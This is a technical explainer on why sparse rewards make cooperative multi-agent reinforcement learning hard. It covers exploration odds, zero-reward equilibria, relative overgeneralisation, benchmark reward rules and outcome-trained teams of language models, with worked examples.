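# Sparse rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why rare successes are hard to find and how well the remedies work

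## Learning in teams from rare rewards: the background

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. In its cooperative form, the agents work as a team, and after every step they all receive the same reward, a number that measures how well the team did. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, list warehouse robots, search and rescue, and air traffic management among the uses of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Jobs like these often have a clear moment of success, such as a shelf reaching the workstation, and little to score before it. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step and non-zero only at such rare events.

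Sparse rewards can keep a team from learning in three ways. First, the agents may hardly ever succeed by chance, and success becomes rarer as it requires more agents. Second, they may succeed and still learn to avoid the actions that led to it, because each agent's part scores badly whenever its partners do something else. Third, all the agents receive the same reward, so the learning algorithm has to work out whose actions earned it and at which steps. Better algorithms have not removed these problems. *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) still treats the number of agents and the length of the task as critical for anyone applying these methods to complex problems.

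### Two robots and a crate

Two robots stand in a storeroom with a crate too heavy for either to move alone. They must both grip it at the same time step and then carry it to the door together. The team earns a reward of 1 when the crate reaches the door and 0 at every other step.

A robot's policy is the rule by which it picks actions: given what the robot has observed so far, the policy returns an action, or a probability for each action. One attempt at the task, from the starting positions to delivery or a time limit, is an episode. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

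$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery 50 steps away contributes $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61, to the present return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it contributes about 0.005. A discount that is harmless on a short task can therefore reduce a single late reward on a long task to almost nothing.

A value function estimates the return to expect. The form $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Q-learning, the method from which many of the algorithms below descend, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after each step:

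$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation. The temporal-difference (TD) error $\delta$ is the gap between a predicted value and the value implied by the next step. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap one update closes.

On the crate task, this rule has no effect for a long time. Suppose, for simplicity, that one controller drives both robots and all its estimates start at zero. At every step without a delivery, the reward, the next value and the prediction are all 0, so $\delta = 0$ and the estimates don't change. The first delivery gives $\delta = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for the final step rises to 0.1, and no other estimate changes. The next time the robots pass through the step before it, $\delta$ is $0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.099$, and that step's estimate rises to about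 0.01. The effect of the reward spreads back one step per pass, so on a 50-step route the value of the first move stays at zero until the robots have followed the route about 50 times. A neural network in place of the table spreads each correction over similar situations. Its random starting values also make the early errors non-zero, but these errors carry no information about the crate.

An on-policy method learns only from steps that its current policy produced and then discards them. An off-policy method can also learn from steps that an older or different policy produced, so it can keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which it draws training batches. The buffer usually has a fixed size, and new steps push out old ones. Reusing experience improves sample efficiency, which means that a method needs fewer steps in the environment to reach a given level of performance. To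 allow for this difference, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many steps, for instance 40 million compared with 4 million in a warehouse task. When the robots make a lucky delivery, an on-policy learner can use it in only one batch. An off-policy learner can reuse it for as long as it stays in the buffer, though a uniform draw from a large buffer will seldom pick it.

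### The formal model of a team

The single controller was a convenience. In the real problem each robot decides for itself on what its own sensors show. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, introduced with a similar example: two robots pushing a box, who lose pushing time whenever they stop to communicate. In the notation of Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it consists of:

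- a set of agents, here the two robots;
- a set of states $s$, each a full description of where the robots and the crate are and who has a grip;
- a set of actions for each agent, with the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ being the combination of the actions that all agents take at the same step;
- a transition function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
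- a reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, which yields one shared reward for every agent, whatever each of them did;
- a set of private observations for each agent, and a function giving the probability of each combination of observations;
- a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode, or a discount factor $\gamma$.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps only that agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. If a robot's sensors do not show whether its partner has hold of the crate, its policy must select an action without that information. Since the reward depends on the joint action, a robot can grip at the right moment and still receive 0 because its partner was elsewhere.

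Amato stresses that only the learning algorithm uses rewards. Agents don't need them to choose actions, and trained agents can operate in an environment that has none. A designer can therefore change the reward during training, provided that the resulting policies still do well at the original task.

Finding the best joint policy is hard even for a planner that knows the whole model. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. The same problem for one agent that sees the full state can be solved in polynomial time. The NEXP-completeness proof constructs a task in which each of two agents sees one square of a grid and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other agent saw. The team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could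 belong to one consistent tiling, so each agent needs a policy that fits the other's in every possible case. Even a problem with four agents, each with four actions and five observations, has about $10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ deterministic joint policies over ten steps, by Amato's count.

These are worst cases, and practical methods aim for good policies rather than optimal ones. Most also use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents may use shared information while learning, typically in a simulator, but each acts on its own observations afterwards.

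### Sparse, delayed, deceptive and noisy rewards

Sparsity describes how often a team receives an informative reward. The crate task is sparse because an untrained team gets a total reward of 0 in nearly every episode, which doesn't distinguish one failure from another.

A delayed reward arrives some time after the actions that earned it, but it isn't necessarily rare. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation* (2024) takes a combat game that normally rewards all damage as it happens and changes it so that the team receives the total when the episode ends. That reward looks sparse when counted by steps, and the paper's full title describes it that way. But any team that does damage still gets a reward at the end of the episode, and a better attempt gets a larger one. The learner only has to work out which actions earned the reward, without first having to find it.

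Rewards are deceptive when small ones lead agents away from a larger one. In Box Pushing, a grid task that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, two agents can move two small boxes and one large box to a target area. The large box earns the largest reward but moves only if both agents push it side by side at the same moment, so an agent that has learned to fetch small boxes has a reason never to be in position for the large one. Agents may be rewarded often in this task, but for behavior that keeps them from moving the large box.

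A noisy reward varies by chance even when the state and the joint action are the same. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 10 once in a hundred pulls and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 1. The first lever averages only 0.1 per pull, but a learner that records only the best result of each action will prefer it. Amato describes this failure in distributed Q-learning, an optimistic method that keeps the highest value found for each action. The method assumes that poor results came from partners' mistakes, so it cannot distinguish those mistakes from bad luck in the environment. Even a deterministic shared reward can look noisy to a single agent, because it depends on teammates' actions that the agent may not see.

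### The algorithms that recur

Independent learners treat their partners as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent runs Q-learning on its own observations and actions. IQL is off-policy and normally uses a replay buffer. Because the partners are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, and the buffer holds data from when the partners behaved differently. Amato describes the assumptions under which IQL converges as an open question.

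Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) is an actor-critic method. It learns a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), and makes an action more probable when it led to a positive TD error. Each agent learns on-policy from its own observations. The method clips each update to limit how much an action's probability changes at once, which allows several updates from the same batch. Implementations usually share one network among all agents, so the agents are not fully independent.

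Value decomposition trains a single value for the whole team, built from a separate value for each agent. QMIX combines the agents' values through a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest value, and the resulting joint action has the highest team value. Because of this restriction, QMIX cannot accurately represent tasks in which one agent's best action depends on what a partner does at the same step, as would happen with the crate if gripping it alone carried a penalty.

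QPLEX loosens this restriction. It splits each agent's value into the value of its best action and an advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. It then combines the advantages using positive weights that can depend on the joint action. In principle, it can represent any team value whose best joint action is made up of the agents' individual best actions. But Amato notes that common implementations compute the weights from the state instead of the agents' joint history, which narrows what QPLEX can represent under partial observation.

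Methods in the third family give each agent its own actor but train a central critic with information from the whole team. After training, the agents need only their actors. In the basic version, multi-agent advantage actor-critic (MAA2C), the critic estimates the value of the current state, and its TD error is used to update every actor. Each batch of on-policy experience is used for one update.

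Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) has the same layout as MAA2C but uses IPPO's clipped updates, so, like IPPO, it can use a batch several times. Its critic, like MAA2C's, often takes only the state as input. Amato shows that such critics give biased estimates when agents see only part of the state, because many histories can lead to the same state. Amato recommends giving the critic both the state and the history. The bias matters little in tasks where the agents see nearly everything.

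### The test tasks and what they pay for

Researchers compare these methods on a small set of simulated tasks. Tasks with the same name sometimes have different reward rules.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food. Every agent and every item has a level, and a group can load an item only if the levels of the agents loading it add up to at least the item's level. Nothing else earns a reward. Papoudakis and colleagues, who released this version of the task, give agent $i$'s share for an item as

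$$r^i = \frac{\text{food level} \times \text{level of agent } i}{\text{sum of all food levels} \times \text{sum of the loading agents' levels}}$$

so that the whole team's returns add up to 1 when it clears the grid. If the grid holds items of level 3 and level 1, and agents of levels 1 and 2 load the bigger item together, they earn 0.25 and 0.5. The remaining 0.25 waits with the smaller item. In fully cooperative experiments all agents receive the same signal. A stricter variant contains only food that all agents must load at once, which makes it the closest relative of the crate.

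The Multi-Robot Warehouse, from the same authors, gives a reward of 1 each time a robot brings a requested shelf to the goal. Robots can turn left, turn right, move forward, and load or unload, and by default they see only the three-by-three square around them. After a delivery, the robot must return the shelf to an empty place, for no reward, before it can fetch another. The number of open requests stays constant, by default one per robot, and a "hard" setting halves it. One robot can complete a delivery alone, and its partners matter mainly because they block the narrow aisles. The reward is rare because a robot must get a long series of moves right, whereas foraging with compulsory teamwork is hard because several agents must do the right thing at the same moment.

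In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a team of units, each controlled by its own agent, fights an army controlled by the game. The default reward is dense. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the damage done to enemies, plus 10 for each enemy killed, plus 200 for winning, and *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes the usual rescaling, which caps the total at 20. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), encourages using the default reward for fair comparison but also offers a sparse option of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Under the sparse option, a team that always loses gets −1 every time, so it can't learn from the reward which defeats were closer.

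"Sparse SMAC" has since come to mean several things. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) rewards agents only when every enemy is dead. It distinguishes this from earlier versions that it calls semi-sparse, which also give a reward when a single enemy or ally dies. Agents can reach a first kill by chance far more easily than a first victory, so results under the two rules do not measure the same difficulty.

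SMAC is slow because it runs the full commercial game. Papoudakis and colleagues needed 8 to 25 seconds to run 10,000 steps of it on one processor thread, compared with 1 to 3 seconds for foraging. *JaxMARL* (2023) introduced a fast substitute, SMAX, as part of a library written for parallel hardware. SMAX keeps the team combat against scripted enemies. According to *GARDEN* (2026), a paper on automatic reward design, SMAX's default reward mixes reward for the task itself with built-in hints, so a result on SMAX is a sparse-reward result only if the experimenter has removed the hints.

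In Spread, one of a family of simple two-dimensional particle worlds, agents must cover an equal number of landmarks. At each step, the team's reward is the negative of the summed distances from each landmark to its nearest agent, minus a penalty for collisions. Because this reward reflects how far the team is from its goal at every step, Spread is the clearest example of a dense reward among these tasks, though the agents still have to work out which of them should cover each landmark.

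Overcooked puts two cooks in a cramped kitchen, where they fill a pot with up to three ingredients, wait for the soup and deliver it. *GARDEN* gives the task reward as 20 points to the team per delivered dish. The environment also has built-in hints, which are extra points for the cook who acts. Adding an ingredient to a pot earns 3 points, fetching a dish when the team needs one earns 3, and lifting out the finished soup earns 5. For a three-ingredient soup, the hints total 17 points before the team receives the 20. Overcooked is therefore a fairly dense task unless the hints are removed, which makes it sparse. Some set-ups lie in between, such as the reference configuration in the JaxMARL library, which fades the hints out during training.

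## How rare a joint success is under random exploration

A small game isolates the first difficulty. Each of $N$ agents picks one of $k$ actions at the same time, without seeing the others' choices. One joint action earns the team a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The crate task contains a game like this when both robots must grip. With three agents and five actions each, there are $5^3 = 125$ joint actions, one for each cell of a $5 \times 5 \times 5$ cube.

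If every agent picks uniformly at random, the team succeeds with probability $k^{-N}$, which is 1 in 125 here. The first success takes 125 attempts on average, but about 37% of teams still have none by then, and 1% have none after 574. Each further agent multiplies the average wait by five, so ten agents need nearly 10 million attempts on average.

Most tasks need more than one correct joint action. If the team must get $T$ of them right in a row, the probability of success falls to $k^{-NT}$. Three agents who need three correct steps succeed once in about 2 million attempts, and with five steps, once in about 30 billion. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MIR*, call this the "exponential sparsity" of the joint action sequences that lead to a reward. In their test mazes, one agent may have to unlock a door before its partner can get through, and the team earns a reward only once everyone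 has reached the goal. Real tasks are usually easier than this formula implies, because many different sequences succeed. If there are $M$ of them, the probability is $M k^{-NT}$, so $M$ has to grow about as fast as $k^{NT}$ to keep success common.

### Why ordinary exploration noise does worse

Agents rarely play uniformly for long. Many value-based methods use ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent picks one of its $k$ actions at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the action it currently values most. The most valued action has probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/k$, and each of the others has probability $\varepsilon/k$. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agents explore independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of these individual probabilities.

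Suppose that all three agents have settled on wrong actions, perhaps only because their random starting values favoured them, and that $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Each agent hits its right action with probability $0.05/5 = 0.01$, and all three do so together with probability one in a million. That is 8,000 times rarer than under uniform play. The odds improve quickly as agents settle on their right actions:

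| Agents settled on their right action | Chance of joint success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.000096 |
| 2 | 0.0092 |
| 3 | 0.88 |

Each of the first two agents to settle on its right action makes success about a hundred times more likely. But the team earns 0 whether none, one or two of its agents are right, so until the team succeeds, no agent can learn from the reward to move towards its right action.

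Much of the loss comes from the agents exploring at different times. If a single shared draw made all three agents explore together 5% of the time, they would succeed with probability $0.05/125 = 0.0004$. That is 400 times the probability with separate draws, though each agent explores just as often.

Experimenters usually start with $\varepsilon$ near 1 and lower it during training. For three agents that all favour wrong actions, the chance of success is $\varepsilon^3/125$, which falls much faster than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ falls linearly from 1 to 0, half of the expected successes come before $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.84. A team that does not succeed early in training is therefore unlikely to succeed later.

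*Exploiting Semantic Epsilon Greedy Exploration Strategy in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured how often agents reached a good final state in a task that required them to keep choosing jointly from a few similar actions. In one setting, agents using ε-greedy reached that state fewer than 10 times. Agents using a variant that corrects ε-greedy's bias against small groups of similar actions reached it about 700 times. With those extra visits, independent Q-learning learned to collect the final reward of 100, which it failed to do under ordinary ε-greedy.

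*MESA* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares exploration strategies theoretically in the climb game, in which two agents earn 1 if both choose a particular action, a slightly smaller reward $1-g$ if neither does, and 0 if only one does. It analyses how many steps a simple learner with a quadratic value function needs to rank the best pair of actions highest. Under uniform play, this takes at least on the order of $k^2/g$ steps. Under ε-greedy with a fixed $\varepsilon$, the bound rises to $k^2/(g\varepsilon)$, and if $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/t$, the number of steps becomes exponential in $k^2/g$. If the two agents always choose the same action, a constant number of steps is enough.

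That last result understates the difficulty because its analysis uses the average data that an exploration policy would produce, which leaves out the wait for the first success. A team that tries only matching pairs still needs $k$ attempts on average to hit the right one. The bounds describe how hard it is to learn from unbalanced data, and this difficulty adds to the waiting times above.

### Equilibria that earn nothing

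A team can also stop searching because it has reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The rewarded cell of the toy game is one. In 12 other cells, exactly one agent is wrong (three agents times four wrong actions), and that agent would gain by switching, so none of these is an equilibrium. The remaining 112 cells are all equilibria, because at least two agents are wrong and the team earns 0 whatever any one agent does alone.

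The general count of zero-reward equilibria is

$$k^N - 1 - N(k-1).$$

Suppose each agent has five actions and only one joint action is rewarded. With two agents, 16 of the 25 joint actions differ from the rewarded one in at least two agents' choices. With ten agents, all but 41 of the 9,765,625 joint actions do.

The climb game in *MESA* has zero-reward equilibria too, once there are at least four agents. They are the joint actions in which at least two agents choose the special action and at least two don't. (The paper's own range also includes the case where just one agent is missing, but that agent would gain by joining in.)

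These equilibria matter for reading a well-known group of theorems. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, set out to break what they call the "curse of multiagents", the exponential growth in the number of joint actions. In their algorithm, each agent stores one value per state instead of one per state and joint action. It picks its own actions with a bandit algorithm, a rule for repeated choice under uncertainty, of a kind that tolerates arbitrary changes in the rewards. Let $H$ be the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the largest number of actions that any one agent has, and $\eta$ the permitted error. The agents then learn a coarse correlated equilibrium within about

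$$\frac{H^5 S A}{\eta^2}$$

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of agents doesn't appear. For ten agents with ten actions each, the formula contains a factor of 10 where earlier methods had 10 billion.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint policy, possibly using shared random numbers, from which no agent would gain by switching to its own separate strategy. Every Nash equilibrium meets this definition, so a team that plays one of the 112 worthless cells forever satisfies the theorem exactly.

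Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, proved a similar result for Nash equilibria in a class of games that includes all shared-reward games. The number of samples their algorithm needs grows with the sum of the agents' action counts (15 in the toy game) instead of the product (125). In each round, each agent in turn learns its best response while the others stay fixed. The algorithm then adopts only the change that helps most, and it stops when no change helps enough.

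If the toy game starts in a cell where all three agents are wrong, each agent in turn tries its five actions while the other two keep theirs fixed, and every trial gives a reward of 0. After these 15 trials the algorithm stops and correctly returns a Nash equilibrium, with a reward of 0. It ends at the rewarded cell only if it starts there or in one of the 12 cells where only one agent is wrong, so it ends with no reward from the other 112 of the 125 starting cells.

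The theorems are still useful for games with conflicting interests, where an equilibrium is often the natural goal. Song and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium in such games can take exponentially many samples even when each agent has only two actions. But for a team with a shared reward, the goal is the best joint policy. An equilibrium requires only that no agent can improve alone, which is a much weaker condition.

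### How much searching the team optimum requires

No exploration method can avoid the search in the toy game. Even a central controller that picks all three actions and never repeats a failed combination needs 63 attempts on average and 125 at worst, because each failure rules out only one combination. Uniform random play needs 125 on average, so perfect coordination only halves the average wait. Coordination helps more when the team must try every joint action. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compares the time needed to see all $m$ joint actions. It takes $m$ steps if the agents agree each time on the least-tried one, and about $m \ln m$ if they pick at random. For 125 joint actions, that is 125 steps compared with about 676.

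Noisy rewards multiply the number of trials needed. *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain, 2021) studies a version of the game in which each joint action has an unknown average reward. All players see the common reward but not one another's actions, and they cannot communicate during play. They agree beforehand to try every joint action once in a fixed order. After that, each player computes an optimistic estimate of each joint action's reward and plays its own part of the action with the highest estimate. Since all players have the same information and break ties in the same way, their estimates match and each can work out what the others did.

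Nguyen, Parada and Chang (2026), in *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithms for Bernoulli Rewards*, improved the method for the case where rewards are either 0 or 1. When the number of rounds $R$ is large, their algorithm tries each inferior joint action about $\ln R / D$ times, where $D$ measures how easily its rewards can be distinguished from the best action's. The resulting loss matches a classical lower bound, so no consistently good algorithm can do better in the long run.

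Suppose the right joint action succeeds one time in ten and each of the others one time in a hundred. Then $D \approx 0.071$, and over 100,000 rounds the formula gives about 161 tries for each wrong joint action, or roughly 20,000 in all. Hiding the players' actions from one another adds nothing to this total, but the total still grows with the number of joint actions. The method also requires the players to follow shared, deterministic rules. Nguyen and colleagues note that private randomness would stop the players from reconstructing one another's actions, and ordinary ε-greedy agents explore with private randomness.

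For tasks with many steps, a lower bound for the team optimum follows from the theory of single agents. Jin and colleagues cite a minimum of order $H^3SA/\eta^2$ episodes for one agent with $A$ actions, which existing algorithms nearly match. A central controller that sees the full state and picks joint actions is just such an agent, with $k^N$ actions. In the worst case, then, finding a nearly optimal team policy takes on the order of

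$$\frac{H^3 S\,k^N}{\eta^2}$$

episodes. Agents that learn separately have less information than this controller, so they can't beat the bound.

Less is known about the easier goal of finding any equilibrium in a shared-reward game. Song and colleagues proved a lower bound that grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, but it was far below what the best algorithms needed. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives another lower bound by giving all agents but one a single action, and says this bound "might be very loose" because the simplification removes the interaction between learners.

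*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) proves that separate learners, with suitable settings, play an optimal joint policy in the long run with probability as close to 1 as desired. This result holds in the limit and doesn't give a useful estimate of how many steps the learners need.

### Teams of language models trained on outcomes

The same arithmetic applies to language models that learn from outcomes. A checker gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is right or the task is complete, and 0 otherwise. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several attempts at the same task and compares them. Attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

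$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt.

If every attempt in the group fails, all the rewards equal their mean of 0, so every numerator is 0 and the group contributes no gradient from the reward. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A penalty for drifting from the original model may still change the weights, but it carries no information about the task.

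Imagine a planner, a solver and a verifier, each of which does its part correctly one time in ten, independently of the others. The team succeeds with probability 0.001. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016,$$

so only about 1.6% of groups contain one. When one does turn up, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the 15 failures about −0.26, so a single success has a strong effect. The expense is in the waiting. Zhang mentions a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 131,000 tokens per attempt. At that length, a team with this success rate would generate some 131 million tokens for each success. Larger groups would more often contain a success, but each success would still take 1,000 attempts on average.

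Unlike the toy agents, language models don't start from uniform play, because they have already been trained. Each model's chance of acting correctly, which is raised to the power $N$, is therefore usually much larger than $1/k$. If each of the three models did its part correctly half the time, the team would succeed in one attempt out of eight, and 88% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. Modest gains in each member's skill can thus turn almost no signal into plenty, provided the starting model already has some of that skill.

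### When more agents do not make the search harder

Adding agents doesn't necessarily make success rarer, because the exponent in $k^{-N}$ is the number of choices that must be right together, and these need not belong to different agents. A single controller for a robot with three joints and five settings per joint has 125 actions to search, the same number as three agents controlling one joint each. One robot, discussed below with goal-reaching methods, even learned faster after researchers divided it among several agents.

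Extra agents can also make success more likely when the task doesn't need all of them. If ten agents act at random and any three of them choosing "grip" can lift the crate, they succeed in 32% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for a team of exactly three. Spare agents help in the same way in ordinary Level-Based Foraging, but not in the stricter variant.

Visible partial success changes the search even more. If each agent in the toy game could see whether its own action was right, all three could search at once and finish within five attempts. A shared score is enough if it reports how many agents are right. The team can then change one agent's action at a time and check whether the score changes. This takes at most 13 attempts for three agents. For ten agents, it takes at most 41 instead of nearly 10 million.

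With such a score, the toy game becomes Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden row of colours and learns how many positions are correct. *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) states that two colours and $n$ positions require on the order of $n/\log n$ guesses. When there are at least about as many colours $k$ as positions, *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives a bound of order $n \log\log n + k$, so growth is not exponential in either case.

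Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, reach a related conclusion for language models. They divide a response into segments, give each segment to a different agent, and compare how many samples this team and a single model need. When the segments are independent, the hardest one determines how many samples the team needs. When later segments depend on earlier ones, the difficulties add up and the team's advantage shrinks. In both cases, Su and Wu define the total reward as the average of the segments' rewards, so a team that gets one segment right earns some reward. Their result doesn't cover tasks that give a reward only when every part is right.

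Sometimes the reward depends on only a small part of the situation. Liu and colleagues give the example of several agents pushing a box around a grid. With two agents on a ten-by-ten grid, the agents and the box can be arranged in a million ways, but the reward depends only on which of 100 squares the box is in. Searching over the box's positions leaves far less to cover, though the agents must still learn to move the box together. Liu and colleagues also show that, in a two-player matrix game where only one player's action affects the reward, searching each player's actions separately reduces the exploration needed from order $k^2$ to order $k$.

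Agents can also detect progress over time. If each correct joint step brings the toy team to a new state that it can recognise and return to, finding three correct steps takes about $3 \times 125 = 375$ attempts instead of 2 million. Exploration bonuses, covered below, try to exploit this by rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar states.

Additional agents can help here by exploring separate copies of the same environment, but only if they can build on one another's findings. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) considers agents that explore in parallel over several learning phases. In its worst case, the environment hides a key, a sequence of $H$ correct actions. With $A$ possible actions per step, $m$ agents uncover at most about $\log_A m$ further actions of the key per phase. At that rate, finding a 20-action key with five options per step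 would take nearly 10 million agents in two phases, but only 625 agents in five phases. With $H$ phases, the required number of agents grows only polynomially.

Finally, *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method for teams of interchangeable agents, which plans for a large team using a random sample of $m$ agents. The amount of learning required then has $m$ in the exponent instead of the team's full size, and the loss in performance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Halving that loss therefore means quadrupling the exponent. The method suits tasks that depend on roughly how many agents are doing each thing. If a single missing agent is enough to lose the reward, a small sample will usually not show that the agent is missing.

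## Why a success that has been found may not be learned

A team may reach its best result often and still learn to avoid it. The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same moment, and both receive the reward in the cell where their choices meet:

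| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Agents that choose at random hit the 11 once in nine rounds on average, so it is easy to find. But an independent learner doesn't see its partner's action. It keeps one value for each of its own actions, and each value settles near the average reward over whatever the partner happens to do. Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, agent 1's averages are

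$$a: \tfrac{11-30+0}{3} \approx -6.3, \qquad b: \tfrac{-30+7+6}{3} \approx -5.7, \qquad c: \tfrac{0+0+5}{3} \approx 1.7$$

So agent 1 drops action a, its part of the joint action that pays 11, and switches to c. Agent 2's averages also favour c. If agent 2 split its other choices evenly between b and c, it would have to choose a more than 61% of the time for a to become agent 1's best action. Agent 2 has no reason to choose a that often while agent 1 avoids it.

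In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the agents first settled on (c, c), for a reward of 5. With agent 2 still playing c, agent 1 found that b earned 6. Once agent 1 played b, agent 2 found that b earned 7, and they stayed at (b, b). An agent that tries a alone from this point lowers the team's reward from 7 to −30, so both would have to switch to a in the same round. Claus and Boutilier proved that if such learners keep trying every action but explore less and less, they almost surely reach an equilibrium, though it may not be the best one.

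Seeing the partner's actions helps little. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that see these actions and store a value for each of the nine cells. These learners still rate each of their own actions by averaging its cell values, weighted by how often the partner has chosen each action, so they get much the same averages as learners that can't see the partner's actions.

### Relative overgeneralisation and sparsity

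Relative overgeneralisation means that an agent avoids its part of the best joint action because that part scores badly on average over what its partners do. In symbols, if $a_i^*$ is agent $i$'s part of the best joint action and $\pi_{-i}$ is its partners' current policy, some other action $a_i'$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i}}\left[R(a_i^*, a_{-i})\right] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i}}\left[R(a_i', a_{-i})\right]$$

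The inequality depends on the partners' policy as well as on the rewards, so the same game can trap one team and not another.

A task can be sparse without this problem. In the earlier game with 125 joint actions and a single reward of 1, each agent's right action averages 0.04 against random partners and its wrong actions average 0. The average favours the right action, but the team rarely sees a reward. In the climbing game, six of the nine cells give a non-zero reward, but the average rewards favour the wrong actions. More random exploration helps in the sparse game, but in the climbing game it only makes the agents' estimates of these misleading averages more accurate.

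A task can also have both problems. Suppose each robot in the storeroom has five actions, gripping the crate together earns 1, and a lone grip gives the team a penalty of $p$. Against a partner that acts at random, gripping averages $0.2 - 0.8p$ and any other action averages $-0.2p$, so gripping looks worse when $p$ exceeds one third. If both robots act at random, they also succeed only once in 25 attempts on average, which gives them few successes to learn from.

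*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects relative overgeneralisation to an older distinction in game theory between payoff-dominant equilibria, which give everyone the most, and risk-dominant equilibria, which are safer for an agent unsure of what the others will do. According to the paper, independent learners that explore converge to the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions.

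However, the paper's example doesn't contain this conflict. Its two agents earn $K$ if both choose action 1, nothing if both choose action 0, and $-P$ if their actions differ. Against an evenly random partner, action 1 averages $(K-P)/2$ and action 0 averages $-P/2$. Action 1 is therefore better however large the penalty, and the agents get stuck at action 0 only if they already favour it.

A third action is enough to change this. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 3 if both choose A, lose 6 if only one does, and earn 0 if neither does. An agent prefers A only if its partner chooses A more than 40% of the time. A random partner chooses A a third of the time, so the agent prefers B or C.

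### Partners that change while an agent learns

For an independent learner, the probability that its action $a_i$ leads to state $s'$ depends on what its partners do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\,\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$$

This probability changes whenever the partners' policy $\pi_{-i}$ changes, even if the physical environment stays the same. This is called non-stationarity. An action that succeeded earlier can fail later because a partner has since learned to do something else. A replay buffer adds to the difficulty by keeping experience from partners' old policies, which the section on prioritised replay discusses.

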